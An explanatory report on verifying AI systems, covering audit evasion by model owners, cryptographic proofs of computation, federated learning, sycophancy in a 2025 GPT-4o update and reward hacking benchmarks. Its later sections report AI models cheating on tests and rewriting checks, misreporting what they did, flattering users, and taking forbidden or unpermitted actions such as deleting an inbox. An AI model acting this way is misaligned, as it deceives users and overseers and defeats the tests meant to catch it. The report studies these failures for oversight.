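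A system's owner can fake a fairness score with very little effort if they know the audit questions. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by one divided by the size of the group. If two groups have 200 people each and the gap between their approval rates is 1 percentage point over the limit, the owner has to change only two of the 400 answers.

One defence against altered answers is to include people whose true outcome the auditor already knows, for instance from earlier use of the public service. If the owner changes m of n answers at random, k such checks catch at least one change with probability 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. For two changes in 400 answers and 20 checks, this probability is under 10%.

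In Godinot and colleagues' method, the owner answers a much larger set of questions without knowing which ones count. The auditor reads the chosen answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. Suppose the owner has to answer 4,000 questions, the auditor secretly uses 400, the limit on the gap is 10 points and the true gap is 11. Suppose also that both groups are equally large and have approval rates near 50%. The gap among 400 randomly chosen people can easily be 5 points off by chance, so to pass with about 95% probability, the owner would have to bring the overall gap down to about 2 points, rather than just 10, by changing about 180 answers. The same 20 checks would then catch the owner about 60% of the time.

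The auditor's own knowledge has to stay secret too. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that an owner who knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose ones that look both fair and honest. They recommend testing the answers against a private labelled dataset, since changing answers to look fair usually makes them less accurate. But the accuracy threshold has to allow for an honest model's ordinary errors, so the test can miss a few changed answers. Changing two answers in 400 shifts accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

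Audit queries can also imitate ordinary traffic. A provider could easily recognise the single letter "x" and return stored answers to it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid such patterns. But when *API-TAIL* calibrated an adapted version of this test to tolerate honest differences between providers, it never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

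Sometimes the auditor is dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a model owner who works through a colluding auditor. It points out that cryptographic checks on a joint audit can show that everyone computed correctly, but not that each auditor entered the model's real answers.

### Proofs of which computation ran

A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that a computation followed a stated procedure without revealing private data such as the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual techniques. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the owner to those weights, then writes the computation as equations and proves that they hold. For matrix multiplication, the owner uses the sumcheck protocol, which checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, or about 20 rounds for a million terms.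 The verifier sends a random challenge in each round and is very unlikely to accept a false claim. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the owner proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand.

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes far longer. Xia and colleagues collected these figures, which come from different hardware and security settings and so aren't directly comparable.

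| What the proof shows | Parameters in the model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The committed model processed a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| The committed model generated a whole text | 124 million | 1 minute per 174 tokens |
| One fine-tuning step followed the stated procedure | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Training applied the stated privacy protection to one example | up to 11.2 million | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds |
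| The finished model reaches a stated score on the auditor's inputs | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The fine-tuning proofs cover only a small set of added weights, with the large base model held fixed, but each still takes about a thousand times as long as the training step. At 249 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 steps would take almost three days. The company Attestable reports the fastest speed in the survey, 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters.

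*zkLLMPoT* (2026), in the last row of the table, certifies the result of training rather than the training steps, so the computation required doesn't grow with the number of steps. The timings used synthetic inputs and the dimensions of real models, so they show how long certification would take but not how well any real model performs.

Other methods save time by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 388 seconds. The paper's protocol commits to the computation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along certain paths through the network. Its proof is larger, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and includes some of the model's weights, which an owner may want to keep secret.

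#### How much a partial proof leaves open

Most of these systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while the deployed model uses floating-point arithmetic. On a long text the two can diverge, and then an honest provider can't produce a proof. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead has the provider commit to the deployed weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. After each response, the provider proves randomly selected parts of the computation to within rounding error.

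If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.5, ten samples would normally be enough, but a cheating provider can discard a failed proof and try again, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With 105 samples, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of the 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is at most 2⁻⁴¹.

The default threshold is 0.5 for both the computation and the generated tokens, so a provider could skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the tokens, on every response and still pass. Song chose this value because common ways of cheating, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, affect nearly all the computation. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the proving work by a factor of about 6.6. In a mode with fewer samples,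 a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds.

#### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they loaded. This attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but Song adds that it works only on certain processors. The auditor also has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust that nobody can extract secrets by observing the chip from outside. That trust may be acceptable if the auditor mainly worries that the provider might cheat to save money, but less so if the chip maker, or someone able to break into the hardware, has a reason to cheat.

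#### A valid proof of a bad result

A zero-knowledge proof could correctly show that the invented policy's committed weights produced its spike of 29 units, even though that allocation is above the limit of 10. Similarly, an owner can prove that training followed the declared procedure on the committed data even if a tenth of the scans are mislabeled.

Such proofs are more useful when combined with other evidence. If a verifier has proved a limit for weights with a particular fingerprint, a proof that the same weights made today's decision shows that the limit applies to that decision. This inference fails if one proof covers the deployed arithmetic and the other covers a simplified version. A certificate like *zkLLMPoT*'s addresses compliance more directly, because the auditor can compare the certified score with the limit, but the value of the result depends on how well the auditor chose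 the inputs.

### Bounding each participant's update in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. For example, each hospital in a group trains on its own scans and sends an update of the weights to a server, which averages the updates. Since an update can reveal private information, secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, but this also hides sabotage. If one of 100 hospitals sends an update of length 1,000, it moves the average by 10, which can outweigh everyone else's contribution. If every update has a length of at most 1, one hospital can move the average by at most 0.01.

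Because the server can't see the updates, each participant has to prove that its own update is within the bound. In RoFL, participants commit to every entry of the update and prove that the values lie in a permitted range. *ByzSFL* (2025) points out that this takes a lot of communication, as a model with a million parameters needs a million commitments from each participant. In EIFFeL, each participant splits its update into secret shares and sends one to every other participant, and the participants check the update together. This allows rules other than a bound on size, but 100 participants have to exchange 9,900 sets of shares, and 1,000 participants have to exchange 999,000.

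The ACORN protocols reduce this overhead. According to *Armadillo* (2025), ACORN-detect has much smaller proofs than RoFL, and ACORN-robust can also identify the cheaters, in a number of rounds logarithmic in the number of participants. An earlier system, zPROBE, saves work by checking a random subset of the entries. If it checked 1% of them and an attacker had altered ten, it would detect the tampering less than 10% of the time.

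A bound on the size of updates, like any limit on parameters, still allows small updates that change the model's behaviour a lot. An attacker can also stay within the bound and push in the same direction every time, so a hospital that can move the average by 0.01 per round can move it by 5 over 500 rounds. *PoCoFL* (2026) treats the bound as one policy among several, and its policies can refer to a participant's private data and to information kept from earlier rounds. A policy that uses information from earlier rounds could in principle cap a participant's total influence over training. *PoCoFL* also applies policies to the server's averaging, which the older systems leave unchecked. The hospitals would have to test the resulting model itself to find out whether it still reads scans correctly.

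## Behaviour that the written limits do not describe

Proofs, statistical tests, runtime guards and audits all check a system against limits that someone has written down. But developers usually train a system because nobody can write the full rule for what it should do. If the hospital could list the pixel patterns that count as suspicious, it could program its classifier by hand. An update can therefore change behaviour that no limit describes and still pass every check.

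The hospital's written limits could fail to cover the classifier's behaviour in four ways. The simplest is that they leave out a property. Suppose the classifier also decides which suspicious scans a doctor sees first. The hospital has limits on sensitivity and specificity but none on the order of the scans, so a retrained version that puts the most urgent scans last would pass.

The hospital may also measure a stand-in for what it wants. It wants the model to find disease, but it scores the model against what radiologists wrote in its records, so a model that repeats the radiologists' mistakes scores better than one that corrects them.

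Some scans may be outside the range the tests covered. If a new scanner produces sharper images than any in the test data, the measured accuracy is not evidence of how accurate the system will be on those images.

Underspecification is harder to notice. It occurs when several different models are equally good according to the data and the test score. Suppose technicians at one hospital put a marker on the scans of patients whom a doctor already suspects of having a disease. One retrained model detects diseased tissue and another detects the marker. Both are 93% accurate on the test, but the second is useless at a hospital that doesn't use markers. Chance, such as the random starting weights, determines which model the developer gets.

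### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The first two gaps appeared in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

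The company gave a fuller account a few days later in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

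The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and were not aimed at sycophancy. The update's measured results were good, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. However, the testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

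Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a candidate model could fail. Some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

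The trial measured whether people liked the responses, and people often like flattery, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Training also used the same stand-in, through a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

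An invented example shows how two harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose training rewards each response with w times a score for honesty plus (1 − w) times its chance of a thumbs-up. When a user's plan is bad, honest criticism scores 1 for honesty and gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time. Praise scores 0 and gets one 75% of the time. Criticism earns the higher reward if

w + 0.60(1 − w) > 0.75(1 − w),

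which requires w to be above about 0.13. If w starts at 0.20 and each change lowers it by 0.05, either change alone leaves it at 0.15, and the model still learns to criticise. Both together lower it to 0.10, and the model learns to praise. Testing each change separately can't reveal this. OpenAI did test the combined model, but without a measure of sycophancy.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The biggest change was that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release. OpenAI had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress. It also committed to blocking a release on qualitative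 evidence alone, even when the user trials look good. Testers can therefore stop an update that breaks no written limit, but a veto based on judgement has no known error rate, and managers in a hurry can still find reasons to ignore it.

### Updates that went wrong in 2026

Anthropic had a similar failure a year later with its coding agent, Claude Code. On 16 April 2026 it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. While investigating user complaints about other problems, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

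One of the other causes was a bug that occurred in states the tests didn't reach. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the agent lost the record of why it was doing things. The change had passed human and automated code review and several layers of automated tests. After users reported the symptoms, Anthropic still needed more than a week to find the cause.

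Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every model affected by a change to these instructions, and it more gradually releases changes that might make the agent less capable. Both measures should help, but some losses in capability will still show up only in use, which is a reason for the gradual release.

In the opposite case, the developer measures the losses and releases the update anyway. OpenAI did this in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to make its responses shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder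 questions from 27.2 to 22.8.

On a mental health test, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version had a similar standard error and the two errors were independent, the drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's note on the update included no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders can see much of what the update made worse but not how much it reduced flattery.

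OpenAI has also withheld a model for behaviour that it once mainly tracked. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two other ways. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The cancellation fits the promise of 2025, but it shows only that the process can catch problems for which OpenAI now has tests.

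### Passing the check without doing the task

AI agents can exploit a stand-in for the real goal much more directly than a flattering chatbot does. If the check on a programming task is whether the tests pass, an agent can look up the expected answers or rewrite the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test task with information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting.

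Cheating rates vary widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results for 25 scenarios that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that the company developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

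The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 again did well compared with its rivals but cheated 11% of the time, while the next best model cheated 39% of the time and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A limit such as "at most 5% cheating" therefore means little unless it specifies the tasks. The Center's researchers had earlier seen an agent use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering a client had requested.

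Someone also has to recognise the cheating. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and flags such cases. Because it can miss some, AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. Stating a rule doesn't always prevent cheating. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in AISI's hacking exercises and then carried them out anyway.

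Cheating undermines the tests used to decide whether to accept an update. Suppose the current model passes 60% of its tasks, including 1 percentage point by cheating, and the candidate passes 70%, including 15 points by cheating. With enough data, a non-inferiority test on the pass rate would accept the candidate, even though the share of tasks completed without cheating has fallen from 59% to 55%.

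#### Rewards that spread

A flawed reward can also affect behaviour outside the setting the developer wrote it for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors mainly to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour responses with such words over responses to the same problem without them.

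Responses written under ChatGPT's "Nerdy" instructions made up only 2.5% of all its responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Yet during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. OpenAI had rewarded the style in one setting, and it spread to others, partly because later training reused some of the model's own responses. No test failed, but users and employees noticed the habit. It was harmless, but the same mechanism could spread a habit that is much harder to see than the word "goblin".

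### Why proofs do not reach language models

A proof would rule out such surprises if someone could state the limit. The standard form, x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, needs a set Y of acceptable outputs, and nobody knows how to define that set for sycophancy. Whether "Your plan is excellent" is flattery depends on whether the plan is good. A developer could train a second model to score flattery and require a low score, but a proof would then cover only the score, and flattery that the second model wrongly scores low would still meet the limit.

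The input range X is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Verifiers cover even infinitely many states of a controller by treating nearby numbers together, which works because a signal strength of 0.500 means almost the same as 0.501. They can't group similarly worded prompts this way, because adding the word "not" can reverse what a prompt asks for.

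Network size is also a problem. According to Fink and colleagues, the leading tools can verify networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLU units. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small language model by current standards, applies about 350,000 nonlinear units to every token. It also generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a 500-token response takes 500 successive steps. Faster verifiers and simpler networks would help with size, but Y would still be undefined.

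Developers can avoid part of the problem by limiting what a model can do instead of what it writes. Pearl mentions an agent that deleted a Meta AI researcher's entire inbox without permission. A guard that asks for confirmation before deleting more than ten emails would stop this, regardless of why the agent tried it. But the GPT-4o update caused harm only through text, which a chatbot has to be able to write.

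### Finding limits in data

When nobody knows which property the written limits are missing, a developer can run the current model and the proposed update on the same prompts, measure thousands of features of the responses, and list those that changed most. People then decide which changes matter and write limits for them.

This method would have found the goblins easily, since use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. But people still have to confirm the proposals. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for similar habits, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a program that banned every animal word that had become more frequent would have made the model worse at answering questions about frogs.

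Chance also produces false proposals. If a developer compares the frequency of 10,000 words and flags each difference that is significant at the 5% level, about 500 words will be flagged even if nothing has changed. Checking those 500 on fresh responses would leave about 25, and a second check on fresh responses would leave one or two.

The developer of an allocation policy can propose monotonicity limits from recorded data, as Zangooei and colleagues suggest, and then use a verifier to check the policy against each one. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a proposed limit, an engineer has to decide whether the policy is wrong in that state or the limit is too broad. Either answer is useful because the engineer judges a concrete case instead of trying to imagine every property in advance.

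The main weakness is that data show what a system did, not what it should have done. If the current system already flatters its users, comparing a new version with it won't reveal the flattery. The developer also still chooses which features to measure. Counting words would have revealed the references to goblins, but probably not GPT-4o's sycophancy, because detecting that required judging whether the praise was deserved.

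### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement between separately trained models is a warning sign of underspecification. If chance decides how a model behaves on inputs that the training data don't cover, such models should disagree on those inputs. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) train several networks that differ only in their random starting point and use a verifier to find the largest disagreement between each pair over a whole input range.

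Take three invented policies that divide capacity according to demand x:

A = 10x, B = 10x + 5 · ReLU(x − 0.8), C = 10x + 50 · ReLU(x − 0.8).

If demand never exceeded 0.8 in training, policies A, B and C all earned the same reward. At full demand, A allocates 10 units, B allocates 11 and C allocates 20. The largest disagreement between A and B is 1 unit, between A and C it is 10, and between B and C it is 9. Each policy's score is its average disagreement with the other two, which is 5.5 for A, 5 for B and 9.5 for C. The method removes C, which has the highest score.

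The researchers tried this on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They trained 16 networks on a short platform, with positions from −2.4 to 2.4, and all 16 did well. They then widened the range to −10 to 10 and repeatedly removed the quarter of the networks that disagreed most with the rest, until three were left. They also ran all 16 on 20,000 test cases from a longer, shifted platform. Eleven did poorly or only moderately well, although nothing in their training results had set them apart. The three networks that the method kept were among the five that did well. Three networks picked at random would all come from those five less than 2% of the time.

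The method is attractive because it needs no written specification of the right decision, but it assumes that good decision rules resemble each other and that bad ones fail in different ways. If the right allocation at full demand were 20 units, the method would have removed the only correct policy. It also discarded two good networks in the cart experiment, though this matters less when the developer needs only one.

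The file format of the 2026 verification contest makes such comparisons easier to set up. Differential verification probably helps less, because separately trained networks don't have similar weights.

For a language model, a developer could only sample prompts and look for those on which separately trained versions disagree. This might reveal behaviour that arose by chance in training, but it would be a poor test for sycophancy. Training with the same thumbs-up reward would encourage flattery in every version, so they could all agree and be wrong.

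### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want formal guarantees for general AI systems despite these obstacles. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

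This proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system's weights. Suppose a large language model proposes next week's schedule for a power grid. A checker can prove that the schedule keeps every line within its limit under all the demand levels in the world model, without analysing the language model. Tegmark and Omohundro add in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that a powerful AI could find the proof without people having to trust it, because checking a proof is simple. Using AI to find proofs becomes more realistic as AI gets better at mathematics.

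A specification can rule out a few catastrophes without defining everything people want, so supporters can also answer the objection that nobody can define good behaviour. For example, "No line carries more than its rated current" leaves out most of what makes a schedule good, but it is precise, and a breach could cause a blackout.

The world model is the harder part to defend. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far more detailed models and measurements than anyone has, especially where biology or human behaviour is involved. If a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million according to the world model, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the guaranteed limit is only about 1%. A more cautious world model, which allows for more things going wrong,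 can lower that limit where a better proof can't, but the system may then have to reject most useful actions.

The specification, like any other written limit, can leave out harmful behaviour. An AI system that advises a government could avoid every listed catastrophe and still mislead the people who rely on it, and nobody can yet write "does not mislead" as a formula over its outputs. Restricting the system to outputs that a verifier can check would prevent some of this harm, but it would also rule out ordinary conversation and most advice. The proposal is therefore much more convincing for power schedules, control software and resource allocation than for an assistant like ChatGPT, because engineers in those areas already have usable models and can state at least some of the limits.
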